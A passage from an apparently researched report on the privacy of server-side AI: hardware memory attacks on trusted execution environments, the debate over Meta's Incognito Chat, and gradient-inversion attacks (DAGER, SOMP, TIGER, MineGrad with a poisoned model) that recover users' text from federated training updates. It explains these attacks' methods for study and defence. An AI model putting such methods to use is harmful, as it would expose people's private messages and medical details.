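Someone who can open the server can attack its memory. AMD's processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, and Meta's white paper explains that the encryption depends on the address where each block is stored. But the encryption doesn't change over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An attacker who records the traffic between the processor and the memory can tell when a value repeats at an address and can sometimes work out what it is.

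In late 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. It works on DDR5, the type of memory in newer servers, and the equipment costs less than $1,000. On Intel processors, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software inside the protected virtual machine. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, uses a board costing about $50 on older DDR4 memory. The board secretly redirects the processor's memory accesses to give an attacker access to protected data.

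These attacks don't work over the internet because the attacker has to install the board in the server and control the server's ordinary operating system. Users of a well-guarded data centre therefore have little to fear from ordinary criminals. The people best placed to carry out such an attack are the operator's staff, suppliers who handle the machines before delivery, and governments that can force the operator to cooperate. The attacks still matter because the main purpose of the TEE is to protect users from the operator.

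The audit found that phones accepted any genuine AMD chip, so an attacker could have bought a server, extracted its keys at home and posed as Meta. Meta now lists its authorised machines, so an attacker needs access to one of them, which rules out most outsiders but not Meta's own staff.

Random routing offers some protection against insiders, because they can't direct a chosen person's request to a machine they have tampered with. But someone who uses the service often may reach that machine by chance. For illustration, suppose an insider controls one machine in 1,000 and each request goes to a random machine, although real routing also depends on region and load. Someone who sends 200 requests then has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of reaching the insider's machine at least once. The insider wouldn't know who sent a request unless the text identified the sender, which is more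 likely in a chat with the assistant because each request contains the whole conversation so far.

The graphics cards also have weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that the H100's memory isn't encrypted, although Biderman and colleagues describe the card as encrypting everything on it. Tapping the memory would be difficult because it sits in the same package as the processor. Meta also leaves NVLink, the connection between cards, unencrypted on this generation. It argues that the connection is very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap it. That is less reassuring if the attacker could be a company able to build its own equipment. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell cards can encrypt the connection.

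Some attacks need only software. AMD excludes certain side channels from its security guarantee, including Prime+Probe, the cache-timing method that Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues used in *Detokenization Leaks* to recover a local model's replies. A server's operator controls what else runs on it, and so is more likely to succeed with such an attack than a spy program on a laptop. Trail of Bits reported that the software might leak information this way when it converts text to tokens, but rated the finding only informational.

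### Is a TEE good enough for private messages?

Incognito Chat extended Private Processing from summaries and writing help to whole conversations with Meta AI. The chats are text-only and disappear when the user leaves them. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay supporting the launch, quotes Mark Zuckerberg comparing its privacy to E2EE. Christakis and Swire call it the closest functional equivalent available for a service that needs a server, but say the two aren't the same. Unlike encrypted messaging between two people, Incognito Chat relies on a chip maker, a relay company and the software in Meta's data centre to keep conversations private.

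The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued against Private Processing in a 2025 article, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*. It points out that the purpose of E2EE is to avoid having to trust the company that carries the messages. Hackers, governments, commercial interests or a change of mind among its leaders could lead Meta to break its promise, and Meta has physical access to the machines. If it extracted a TEE's signing key, it could make any computer look like a genuine TEE, and phones would send their messages there. The ACLU concludes that Meta could probably read messages sent to its AI if it wanted to or was forced to.

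The 2025 attacks strengthen this argument because they showed that such keys can be extracted cheaply on at least some hardware. An attacker who extracts a key from a chip doesn't need the vendor's help, but Meta says in its threat model that defeating the attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors, and it treats that collusion as out of scope.

The ACLU's complaint about openness also still has some merit. In 2025 it objected that Meta had promised researchers only program files and part of the source code, which makes it hard to assess the whole system. Even *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* acknowledged that Meta had not fully provided the outside access it promised. The ACLU's argument about Advanced Chat Privacy is less convincing. Because the setting blocks AI features, the ACLU sees it as an implicit admission that those features leak data, but people may want to keep their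 messages away from an AI even if it leaks nothing.

The essay's main reply is that the remaining risks require sophisticated attacks, whereas a court order is enough to expose chats on an ordinary server. Its example is a lawsuit by The New York Times in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve data. Under a similar order, Meta would have no stored Incognito conversations to hand over. To obtain future ones, it would have to attack its own hardware, put altered software in the public log or change the WhatsApp app so that it skipped the checks. Changing the app would be a serious risk, but not one specific to AI, because a malicious update could also copy ordinary encrypted messages.

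Much of the disagreement comes from comparing TEEs with different alternatives. Someone who wants to ask a powerful chatbot about a biopsy would otherwise probably use an ordinary server, and a TEE is far better than that. But a group chat is already end-to-end encrypted, so sending its messages to a TEE for a summary makes them somewhat less secure, even for members who didn't ask for the summary. Summarizing on the phone would be better for them, and Portnoy and Klosowski likewise consider AI less concerning when it runs entirely on the device.

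Because Meta can't read the chats, its staff also can't review dangerous ones. Other chatbot companies use automated filters to pick out conversations for human review, for example when a user seems to be planning violence. In Incognito Chat, the model can refuse a request or steer the conversation elsewhere, but staff see a message only if the user reports it. Meta could add a filter inside the TEE that sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues against this because users couldn't predict which conversations the filter would send, and the reviewers' copies would be exposed to court orders, hackers and curious employees.

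## What do shared training updates reveal about the text behind them?

Meta's Private Processing and similar systems protect a message while a model answers it. If a device also helps train a shared model on its owner's messages, it sends out an update computed from them. The server that collects the updates also supplied the model, so it can compute the update that any guessed text would have produced and compare it with the one it received. When a device trains on a small amount of text and sends its update without further protection, current attacks can recover nearly every word.

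### What the server receives in one round

Suppose a phone has 16 messages to learn from and processes them in batches of four. For each batch, it computes the gradient and moves the parameters a small step. Four batches make one pass through the messages. A phone with N messages that makes E passes in batches of B takes

U = E × N / B

local steps. With ten passes, the phone in this example takes 40.

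The phone then sends its new parameters, and the server subtracts the old ones. With plain gradient descent and a step size η, the server can compute

(W_old − W_new) / η = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_U

which is the sum of the gradients from all the steps. Each of those gradients is already an average over the messages in a batch, so the messages arrive mixed together.

An update is also large. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Llama-2-7B, it contains 16.8 million numbers. The attacks below assume an honest-but-curious server that sees each device's update separately.

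### Adjusting a guess until its gradient matches

The first attack of this kind, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), dates from 2019. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, describe it as a search for invented data whose gradient matches the real one:

x′, y′ = arg min ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

Here g is the gradient the server received, L is the loss (the model's prediction error), x′ is the invented input and y′ is the answer the model should give for it. The attacker starts with random numbers for x′ and y′, computes the gradient they produce, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring that gradient closer to g, and repeats. DLG worked on small batches of images and simple models.

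Text is harder to recover because the attack has to adjust embeddings and then convert them to tokens, as ActInv does with activations. TAG applied gradient matching to text this way, but it often recovered the right words in the wrong order.

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) alternated between searching for text that fits the shared gradient and rearranging the guessed text, using the language model GPT-2 to help score the rearrangements. GPT-2 gives "my biopsy is on Friday" a much higher probability than "Friday my on is biopsy", so the first order scores better if both fit the gradient about equally well. LAMP also used the typical length of embedding vectors to guide the search.

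*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two attacks on short example sentences. Each cell in the table gives ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, followed by ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. BERT is an encoder, so each token's vector depends on the whole sentence. GPT-2 is a decoder, the usual design for chatbots, so each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point.

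| Attack | BERT, 1 sentence | BERT, 8 sentences | GPT-2, 1 sentence | GPT-2, 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 0.79 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| LAMP | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.09 / 0.02 |

The language model made a large difference for single sentences, but both attacks on GPT-2 failed with batches of only eight. A reader could reasonably have concluded from these results that chatbot-style models were safe to train this way.

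### Why a gradient gives away its tokens

The later attacks use some algebra that applies to every linear layer, meaning a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. Attention contains several, including the one that computes each token's query vector. Let Z be this layer's input, with one row of d numbers for each token in the batch, and let W be its weight matrix. The output is

Q = ZW

A small change to the weight Wᵢⱼ changes output j of token t in proportion to Zₜᵢ. Adding up the effects on the loss over all tokens gives

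∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ Zₜᵢ · ∂L/∂Qₜⱼ

In matrix form, with G for ∂L/∂Q, this is

∂L/∂W = ZᵀG

If zₜ is the vector of token t and the batch has b tokens, column j of the gradient is therefore

G₁ⱼz₁ + G₂ⱼz₂ + … + G_bⱼz_b

The server doesn't have the numbers in G, but whatever they are, every column is a combination of the token vectors and so lies in their span, the set of all such combinations.

Suppose the private text consists of two tokens, each with a vector of four numbers: "biopsy" is (1, 0, 2, 1) and "Friday" is (0, 1, 1, −1). The layer has two outputs. The row of G for "biopsy" is (2, 1), and the row for "Friday" is (1, −1). The server receives these two columns:

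- 2 × biopsy + Friday = (2, 1, 5, 1)
- biopsy − Friday = (1, −1, 1, 2)

In both columns, the third number is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. Neither column is a token's vector, but every combination of the two follows the same two rules. The server can work out the rules from the columns and check the vector of each token in the vocabulary against them.

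| Candidate | Vector | Third number should be | Fourth number should be | In the span? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biopsy | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Friday | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| birthday | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 3 | 0 | No |
| Monday | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | No |

"Birthday" breaks the first rule and "Monday" breaks the second. With thousands of dimensions there are usually thousands of rules, so a wrong token will almost never satisfy them all by accident.

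The test works only if the whole batch contains fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions (b < d). In the toy example, four tokens with independent vectors would fill all four dimensions, leaving no rules, so every word would pass. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, and Llama-2-7B's have 4,096, enough for 341 messages of 12 tokens each.

The matrix G must also have rank b, which means that no token's row is a combination of the other rows. If the rows were (2, 1) and (4, 2), the columns would be (2, 4, 8, −2) and (1, 2, 4, −1), which point in the same direction, so the server would learn only one combination of the two tokens. Petrov and colleagues report that the condition normally holds in practice. It regularly fails when a model learns to predict the next token. The last token of each text serves only as an answer to predict, so its vector doesn't affect the loss, and the attack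 would miss "know" in the biopsy sentence.

### Recovering whole sentences

DAGER uses this test twice. Because computers round numbers, it measures how far each candidate vector v lies from the span and accepts small distances:

distance(v) = ‖v − proj(v)‖

where proj(v) is the point in the span closest to v. The attacker first tests the whole vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer, which shows which tokens were in the batch. In GPT-2, a token's input vector also depends on its position, so the same test gives the position. In Llama it doesn't, and the attacker gets an unordered collection.

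The second attention layer's gradient reveals the order of the tokens, because in a decoder each vector entering that layer also reflects the earlier words. The attacker starts with a possible first token, such as "My", and tries each recovered token as the next one. For each attempt, the attacker runs the sequence through the first layer and checks whether the new vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. "My biopsy" passes this check, for example, while "My Friday" fails. The attacker extends every sentence in the batch this way, much as SipIt recovers a prompt from activations.

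In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first test reduced GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second left only the 32 correct ones. The table below shows ROUGE-1 for larger batches of sentences from film reviews.

| Sentences in the batch | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
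| Llama-2-7B (4,096 dimensions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GPT-2's sudden drop is consistent with the limit on the number of tokens. The much larger Llama model leaks more because its vectors have more dimensions, so moving to bigger models increases the leakage. The attack took over two hours per batch of 128 sentences. On GPT-2, it took 3.5 hours for 100 batches of eight film-review sentences, compared with about 10 hours for TAG and 50 for LAMP.

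Length alone doesn't prevent a text from being recovered. In a single test, DAGER perfectly recovered 512 tokens from a European Court of Human Rights case, where LAMP scored 0.10. Encoders are harder to attack because every vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can't check the beginning before knowing the rest. DAGER must instead try up to 10 million combinations of tokens. For BERT, its ROUGE-1 score on film-review sentences fell from 1.00 for one sentence to 0.37 for eight.

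### Separating many long texts

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses batches of long texts, where DAGER tends to mix up one text with another. For example, DAGER reconstructed "lack of choreography" as "lack of money" from a batch of four film reviews.

SOMP doesn't try to settle each token immediately. It first ranks the vocabulary by how well each token fits the gradients of the separate attention heads, and keeps a pool of plausible tokens. From these it builds many candidate sentences, favouring fluent ones. It then computes the gradient gᵢ of each candidate and looks for a small set that adds up to the received gradient:

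g ≈ Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ

where the αᵢ are weights. The attack picks the candidate whose gradient best matches g, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. It stops when almost nothing remains or it has as many texts as the batch contained. This last stage contributed most to the results.

Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, using IMDB film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

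| Reviews in the batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| DAGER | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| SOMP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

For 16 reviews, Li and Li report scores of 0.76 for SOMP and 0.32 for DAGER. They label these scores ROUGE-L, but elsewhere they label some scores from the same table ROUGE-2, so it isn't clear which measure they used. The gap between the attacks is large either way. They also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128.

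The attack can run on one consumer graphics card, where it took 11 to 22 minutes to attack 16 reviews in GPT-2, depending on how many candidates it kept. It also worked in five languages on Qwen3-8B, scoring from 0.73 for French to 0.84 for Chinese with batches of 16.

### Encoders and rounded numbers

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replace DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a search. Their attack starts with random embeddings, runs them through the first layers of the model and adjusts them to reduce their total distance from the spans:

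loss = Σₗ distance(zₗ / ‖zₗ‖)²

where zₗ is the guessed vector at layer l, and the attack measures its distance from the span of that layer's gradient. Dividing by the length stops the search from reaching a low loss by shrinking every vector to zero. TIGER uses 15 layers and tries 500 different starting points. For decoders it works through each text one token at a time.

For encoders, TIGER adjusts its guesses for the whole batch at once, so several can converge on the same sentence because that sentence fits the span. TIGER therefore also requires the guesses together to account for the whole span. Without this requirement, ROUGE-1 in one test fell from 0.72 to 0.41, and none of ten attacks found all four sentences in the batch.

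The encoder results are for Google's EmbeddingGemma-300M, which turns text into vectors for uses such as document search. Each text had 16 tokens, and the scores are ROUGE-1.

| Texts in the batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| TIGER | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

TIGER recovers words more accurately than their order. For a single text of 256 tokens, it scored 0.65 on ROUGE-1 but only 0.27 on ROUGE-L, which depends on word order. Whoever runs the server could still learn a good deal from a jumbled list containing "biopsy", "Friday" and "sister".

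On the decoder Gemma-3-4B, TIGER scored only slightly higher than DAGER (0.92 against 0.86) for batches of eight short texts. But when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, TIGER's score fell from 0.99 to 0.95, while DAGER's fell to zero. TIGER also tolerates some deliberately added noise.

DAGER's failure on 16-bit numbers is surprising, because Petrov and colleagues reported scores above 0.99 for Llama models in a 16-bit setting. Three people worked on both DAGER and TIGER, so a misunderstanding of DAGER is unlikely. The two tests used different models and perhaps different 16-bit formats, and DAGER depends heavily on the cutoff distance it uses to reject tokens. It may need careful tuning for each model, which would make it less dependable for a real attacker than its best scores suggest.

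Unlike DAGER, TIGER requires the attacker to know how many texts the batch contains and how long each one is. Each TIGER result comes from only ten batches of at most 256 tokens each.

### Are these tests too easy?

Attacks score best when a device trains on a few texts, takes one step and sends an exact gradient. Researchers have long doubted that results from such tests tell us much about real systems. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), a study of images, concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk.

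*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) makes the most thorough case for this view. It reviews the attacks and tests several under more realistic conditions, but only on images.

In tests on images, extra local training steps quickly spoiled the reconstructions. The LPIPS score measured how much a reconstruction differed from the original, and anything above 0.1 counted as unrecognisable. With batches of four small images, one attack's score rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.25 after eight. Attacks worked poorly on batches of more than about 30 images and succeeded only in the early rounds of training. Reconstructions also missed private details. For example, one might show a clock's outline but not the time. Rounding each number in the gradient to 2 bits stopped the attacks and reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5%.

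Fan and colleagues replied that the earlier attacks had failed because they searched badly. A model usually has far more parameters than an image has pixels, so two images are very unlikely to produce the same gradient, and the gradient should be enough to identify the right image. The earlier attacks returned noisy pictures that didn't closely match the received gradient, which suggests that the search had stopped too soon.

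FedLeak, an attack by Fan and colleagues, makes two changes to the search. It compares only the largest half of the gradient's entries, and it checks the slope slightly ahead of the current guess to avoid overshooting. The team also surveyed how people use federated learning and found that batches usually contain 16 to 64 examples, and that devices most often take either one training step or one pass through their data.

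In a test of the FedLeak attack, 100 simulated devices each held 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue. One pass through a device's images in batches of 16 took about 12 training steps. The quality of the reconstructions, measured by PSNR, fell from 18.4 after one step to 13.6 after 12. A score below 10 means that nothing meaningful is left. Volunteers judged that 20% of FedLeak's reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack.

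The two groups agree that local steps protect images but disagree about how much. A one-in-five chance of exposure is far better than near-certainty, but it's hardly acceptable for medical scans. The extra steps also lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

Local steps seem to matter much less for text. Petrov and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 16 film-review sentences in batches of four, and Li and Li repeated the test with SOMP. The scores are ROUGE-1.

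| Passes through the text | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local steps | 8 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| DAGER | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SOMP | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The algebra explains why. Training changes W and G at every step, but in the first attention layer the token vectors in Z stay the same as long as the embedding matrix does. The total change in W after U steps is therefore

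W_old − W_new = η(ZᵀG₁ + … + ZᵀG_U) = Zᵀ · η(G₁ + … + G_U)

This is still a matrix whose columns are combinations of the token vectors, so the server can use the same test. In the second layer, the vectors drift as the first layer changes, which makes the test less exact. Larger steps cause more drift, and when Petrov and colleagues made the step size five times larger, DAGER's score after ten passes fell from 0.95 to 0.84. The equation also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the change to each parameter separately, which would disturb the pattern.

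Later rounds of training don't seem to protect text either. DAGER did almost as well on a GPT-2 already trained for two passes on film reviews as on the original model. Petrov and colleagues also attacked models learning to predict the next token, as chatbots do, and scored above 0.99. Most earlier text attacks had targeted models that classify sentences, so this result answers a doubt that Du and colleagues raised about language models.

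Du and colleagues also point out that GPT-3 trained on batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, far more than any of these attacks can handle. But GPT-3 was trained in a data centre, while a phone contributes only its owner's text, and perhaps very little of it in one round. Their objection about partial updates is stronger, because devices often share only an adapter or a few layers, which gives the server less information for recovering the text.

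The amount of text behind an update matters more for privacy than the number of training steps. If a phone trains on 100 messages of 12 tokens each, the total of 1,200 tokens is well below Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, and training on the same messages 20 times adds little protection. With 1,000 messages, the total is 12,000 tokens, nearly three times the number of dimensions, so DAGER's exact test should fail, although SOMP's results suggest an attacker could still recover some of the text.

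## Does sharing only a few parameters reveal less?

DAGER, SOMP and TIGER work best when the server receives the gradients of complete weight matrices. But federated systems for language models usually share only a small part of the update, because the full gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, far too much for a phone to upload in every round.

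A smaller upload usually reveals less. How much less depends on what the device leaves out, because a short text contains so little information that a tiny part of the gradient may be enough to identify it.

### Ways to send less

A device can freeze most of the model's layers and train only the rest. *Why Go Full?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method, FedPart. It trains one or a few layers in each round, going from the first layer to the last and then starting again.

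A device can also train all the parameters but send only the largest changes. FLASC, the method in *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (Kuo, Raje and colleagues, 2024), does this with a LoRA adapter, treating the changes it doesn't send as zero.

Sharing a LoRA adapter saves bandwidth because participants send only its two thin matrices, A and B. The bottleneck adapter, an older type, is a small extra module that compresses each token's vector into fewer numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and expands the result to the original width.

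Any privacy benefit from FLASC or FedPart is a side effect of reducing communication. FLASC is mainly meant to save bandwidth, since phones may upload up to eight times more slowly than they download. It matched ordinary LoRA on four image and text tasks with as little as a tenth of the communication. In one text-classification test, it reached 70% accuracy in about a sixteenth of LoRA's communication time, with devices sending as few as one in 64 of the adapter's entries. FedPart cut communication by 85% in one image model and by 66% in a language model.

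### Fewer equations for the same unknowns

The case for a privacy benefit treats reconstruction as a system of equations. If x is the private data and Δw₁ to Δwₙ are the changes to the parameters, then

(Δw₁, Δw₂, …, Δwₙ) = f(x)

Each parameter change the server receives gives one equation for the unknown contents of x. Sending only one layer's changes removes most of the equations but leaves the same number of unknowns, so Wang and colleagues expect partial updates to leak less.

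In a test on a small image-recognition network, DLG, the 2019 gradient-matching attack, reconstructed images less accurately from the first or last layer's update alone than from the full update. The average PSNR, which is higher for more accurate reconstructions, was 17.1 with the full update, 12.5 with only the first layer and 13.8 with only the last. The best single reconstruction scored 25.6 from the full update and no more than 16.9 from either layer alone.

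This is limited evidence, because DLG was already five years old and newer attacks search much better. In its main tests, FedPart also ran five rounds of full updates at the start and five more between cycles, and a curious server could attack those.

### Twenty tokens and 589,824 numbers

Removing equations helps only if too few remain, and text has few unknowns. BERT-base has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so it takes about 15 bits to say which token occurs at a given position. A 20-token sentence therefore needs about

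20 × 15 = 300 bits

The query matrix in one of BERT's attention layers has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, or 0.54% of the model. At 16 bits per number, its gradient takes up 9.4 million bits, over 30,000 times as many as the sentence. Even a rank-8 LoRA adapter for that matrix has 12,288 numbers, or about 197,000 bits.

This count shows only that the gradient is large enough to encode the sentence. Many of the numbers repeat the same information, and some different texts might produce nearly the same gradient, so finding out whether an attacker can recover the text requires attempting the attack.

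In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) adapted LAMP, the attack that uses GPT-2 to favour fluent text. Their version searches for text whose gradient matches the real one, comparing only the parts the server received. They ran it on ten batches from each of three datasets. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for short sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences.

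| Gradient the server has | Share of BERT-base | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (original LAMP) | 100% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| First layer | 6.47% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| First layer's query matrix | 0.54% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

For one sentence, the attack did better with the single matrix than with the layer that contains it, though this may be partly chance in such a small test. It often did better still with matrices in the middle of the model, and a few gave results close to those from the full gradient. The attack reconstructed "harriet alternated folk songs and pop songs together" as "harriet alternated songs and pop folk songs together" from one key matrix in about the fifth layer. It recovered words better than their order. With the first query matrix, the score for pairs of neighbouring words was 0.27, compared with 0.58 for the full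 gradient.

The attack weakened quickly as the batch grew, but LAMP also weakened when it had every gradient. On longer film-review sentences in batches of four, the scores were 0.21 with the full gradient and 0.25 with only the query matrix's gradient, so both attacks largely failed. These results mainly show that hiding 99% of the gradient adds little protection for a single short sentence. They can't show how much protection it would add against a stronger attack such as DAGER, which needs the gradients of only two attention layers.

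### What LoRA hides

LoRA removes more than Li and colleagues did, because the server never receives the gradient of the original matrix W at all. Let Z again be the layer's input, with one row per token, and G the gradient with respect to its output. With the adapter, the output is

Q = Z(W + AB)

and the device computes two gradients:

∂L/∂A = ZᵀGBᵀ

∂L/∂B = AᵀZᵀG

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Because B is zero, ∂L/∂A is also zero at the first step. ∂L/∂B is not zero, but each of its columns is a combination of the vectors Aᵀz, where z is a token's vector. If the rank r is 8, the server sees each token only through the 8 numbers in Aᵀz, not the 768 or 4,096 in z.

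The toy vocabulary from the discussion of DAGER shows how this affects the span test. "Biopsy" was (1, 0, 2, 1) and "Friday" was (0, 1, 1, −1). Suppose r = 2, and A keeps only two numbers: the sum of the first and fourth, and the third. "Biopsy" becomes (2, 2) and "Friday" becomes (−1, 1). These vectors point in different directions, so their combinations fill the whole plane, which includes the shortened vectors for "birthday" and "Monday". The server can no longer rule those words out.

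The zeros in B provide protection for only one step. After that, B is no longer all zeros, and the gradient of A has r columns, each a combination of full-width token vectors. If a device takes several local steps before uploading, its first update already includes the change in A.

DAGER can use these columns only if the batch has at most r tokens. With more tokens, r columns can't span all their vectors, so even the correct words fail the test. Sami, Sen and Güler (*MineGrad*, 2026) note that r is typically between 1 and 64. When they ran DAGER on 16-token texts, its scores fell sharply once the rank dropped below 16. The biopsy sentence has 12 tokens, so it would be safe from this exact test at rank 8 but not at rank 16.

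### Searching with too few directions

A search can still find a good guess when an exact test fails. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) combines gradient matching with a penalty on guessed embeddings that lie outside the gradient's span. With an adapter, it adds a second penalty on the directions that the gradient doesn't cover, because changes in those directions would otherwise go unpenalized.

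The attack then puts the recovered tokens in order. It tries each one in the first position, computes the gradient of that short text, and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the gradient the server received. It repeats this for each later position. For BERT with all parameters shared, this step raised the score for neighbouring word pairs from 0.13 to 0.90.

Meerza and colleagues tested two federated variants of adapter training. SLoRA gives LoRA a better starting point, and FedAdapter enlarges bottleneck adapters during training. SLoRA's rank and FedAdapter's width were both 32. The scores below are ROUGE-1 for batches of four CoLA sentences.

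| Model | All parameters shared | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Adapters gave protection here, most of all for the largest model. With full gradients, large models leak more because their token vectors are longer, but an adapter of width 32 passes on only 32 dimensions, whatever the vectors' length. The new attack improved only moderately on DAGER, which scored 0.49 for Llama with SLoRA, so most of the drop in attack scores seems to come from missing information rather than a poor search.

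An attack that scores 0.56 can still expose a diagnosis or a name. In another test, on hospital notes, the attack on GPT-2 scored 0.88 with all parameters shared, 0.66 with SLoRA and 0.54 with FedAdapter.

The paper describes using the gradient of the first query matrix, but a device that trains only an adapter wouldn't compute or send that gradient, so it is unclear how the method would obtain it. The second penalty also can't restore what the adapter discards. It steers the search toward embeddings inside the covered directions, but the real embeddings may lie partly outside them.

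### A wide adapter leaks like a full layer

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called UTR that got nearly perfect results against bottleneck adapters. UTR relies on an adapter directly after the embedding layer, as in some designs for multilingual models.

The first part of a bottleneck adapter consists of units, each with a list of weights w and one extra number b, its bias. If only one token activates a unit, and v is that token's vector, then

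∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂b) · v

The server receives both gradients and can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get v. For example, if the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradient is (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), v is (1, 0, 2, 1), the toy vector for "biopsy".

Usually several tokens activate the same unit, and the division gives a mixture of their vectors. UTR collects the mixtures from all the units and checks which vocabulary entries lie in their span, which produces an unordered bag of words. The attack then builds sentences from the bag, drops those with repeated words, bad grammar or little meaning, and checks the rest against the gradient of an adapter further into the model.

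On Qwen2.5-7B, UTR scored 1.00 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of up to 128 sentences from all three test datasets. It did equally well on GPT2-Large with CoLA, but with film-review sentences its score dropped from about 1.00 for batches of 32 to zero for batches of 64.

Chen and colleagues give two explanations for why GPT-2 is harder to attack than Qwen, and the more convincing one is the width of the adapter. They prove that the attack can recover at most as many different tokens as the adapter has units, and Qwen's adapter has more units than GPT-2's. They also suggest that GPT-2 is harder to attack because each token attends only to earlier ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen works the same way.

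These adapters were also very wide, at 640 units in GPT2-Large and 1,792 in Qwen, which is half the width of each model's own vectors. Meerza and colleagues used 32. The extra width probably explains much of the difference between a perfect score and one of 0.4 to 0.5. When Chen and colleagues made the adapters narrower, UTR recovered less. They also say that UTR wouldn't directly work on LoRA, so its scores show a risk in this particular design rather than in adapters generally.

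### A malicious server can choose what leaks

The attacks described so far assume an honest-but-curious server. In federated fine-tuning, the server usually supplies the pretrained model and the adapter's starting values. Sami and colleagues show what a server could do by tampering with both.

Their attack, MineGrad, reverses LoRA's usual starting point by having the server fill A with zeros and choose the numbers in B. (Sami and colleagues swap the two letters.) The product AB is still zero, but the gradient ∂L/∂A = ZᵀGBᵀ no longer is, so the server receives combinations of full token vectors from the first step.

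To separate the tokens, the server also poisons the frozen model. An ordinary model may add a position vector to each word's embedding, whose numbers are usually between −1 and 1. The poisoned model adds about 100 and −100 at two places in the embedding, and these places are different for each position in the text. The server arranges the layers so that each token's weight in a given column depends on the product of its numbers at two chosen places. That product is about −10,000 for the token at the targeted position and close to zero for the others, so the column is almost a pure copy of the targeted token's vector.

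One layer can expose r tokens this way, and the server can make each layer target different positions, so four layers with rank 4 expose 16 tokens. On RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores of 1.0 on all five datasets. A lower rank therefore doesn't stop the attack if the model has enough layers.

Larger batches help more. MineGrad recovered 98% to 100% of tokens from batches of 8 texts, 60% to 66% from batches of 32, and 42% to 52% from batches of 64. Longer texts also reduced its success.

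The poisoned model is useless for its real task, so a user who watched the training would notice a problem, but phones usually train in the background and the attack needs only one round. A device could protect itself from poisoned weights by accepting only a pretrained model whose fingerprint matches a version that outsiders have examined. The device still couldn't detect a server that only stores and studies updates from an unpoisoned model.

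### When several inputs fit

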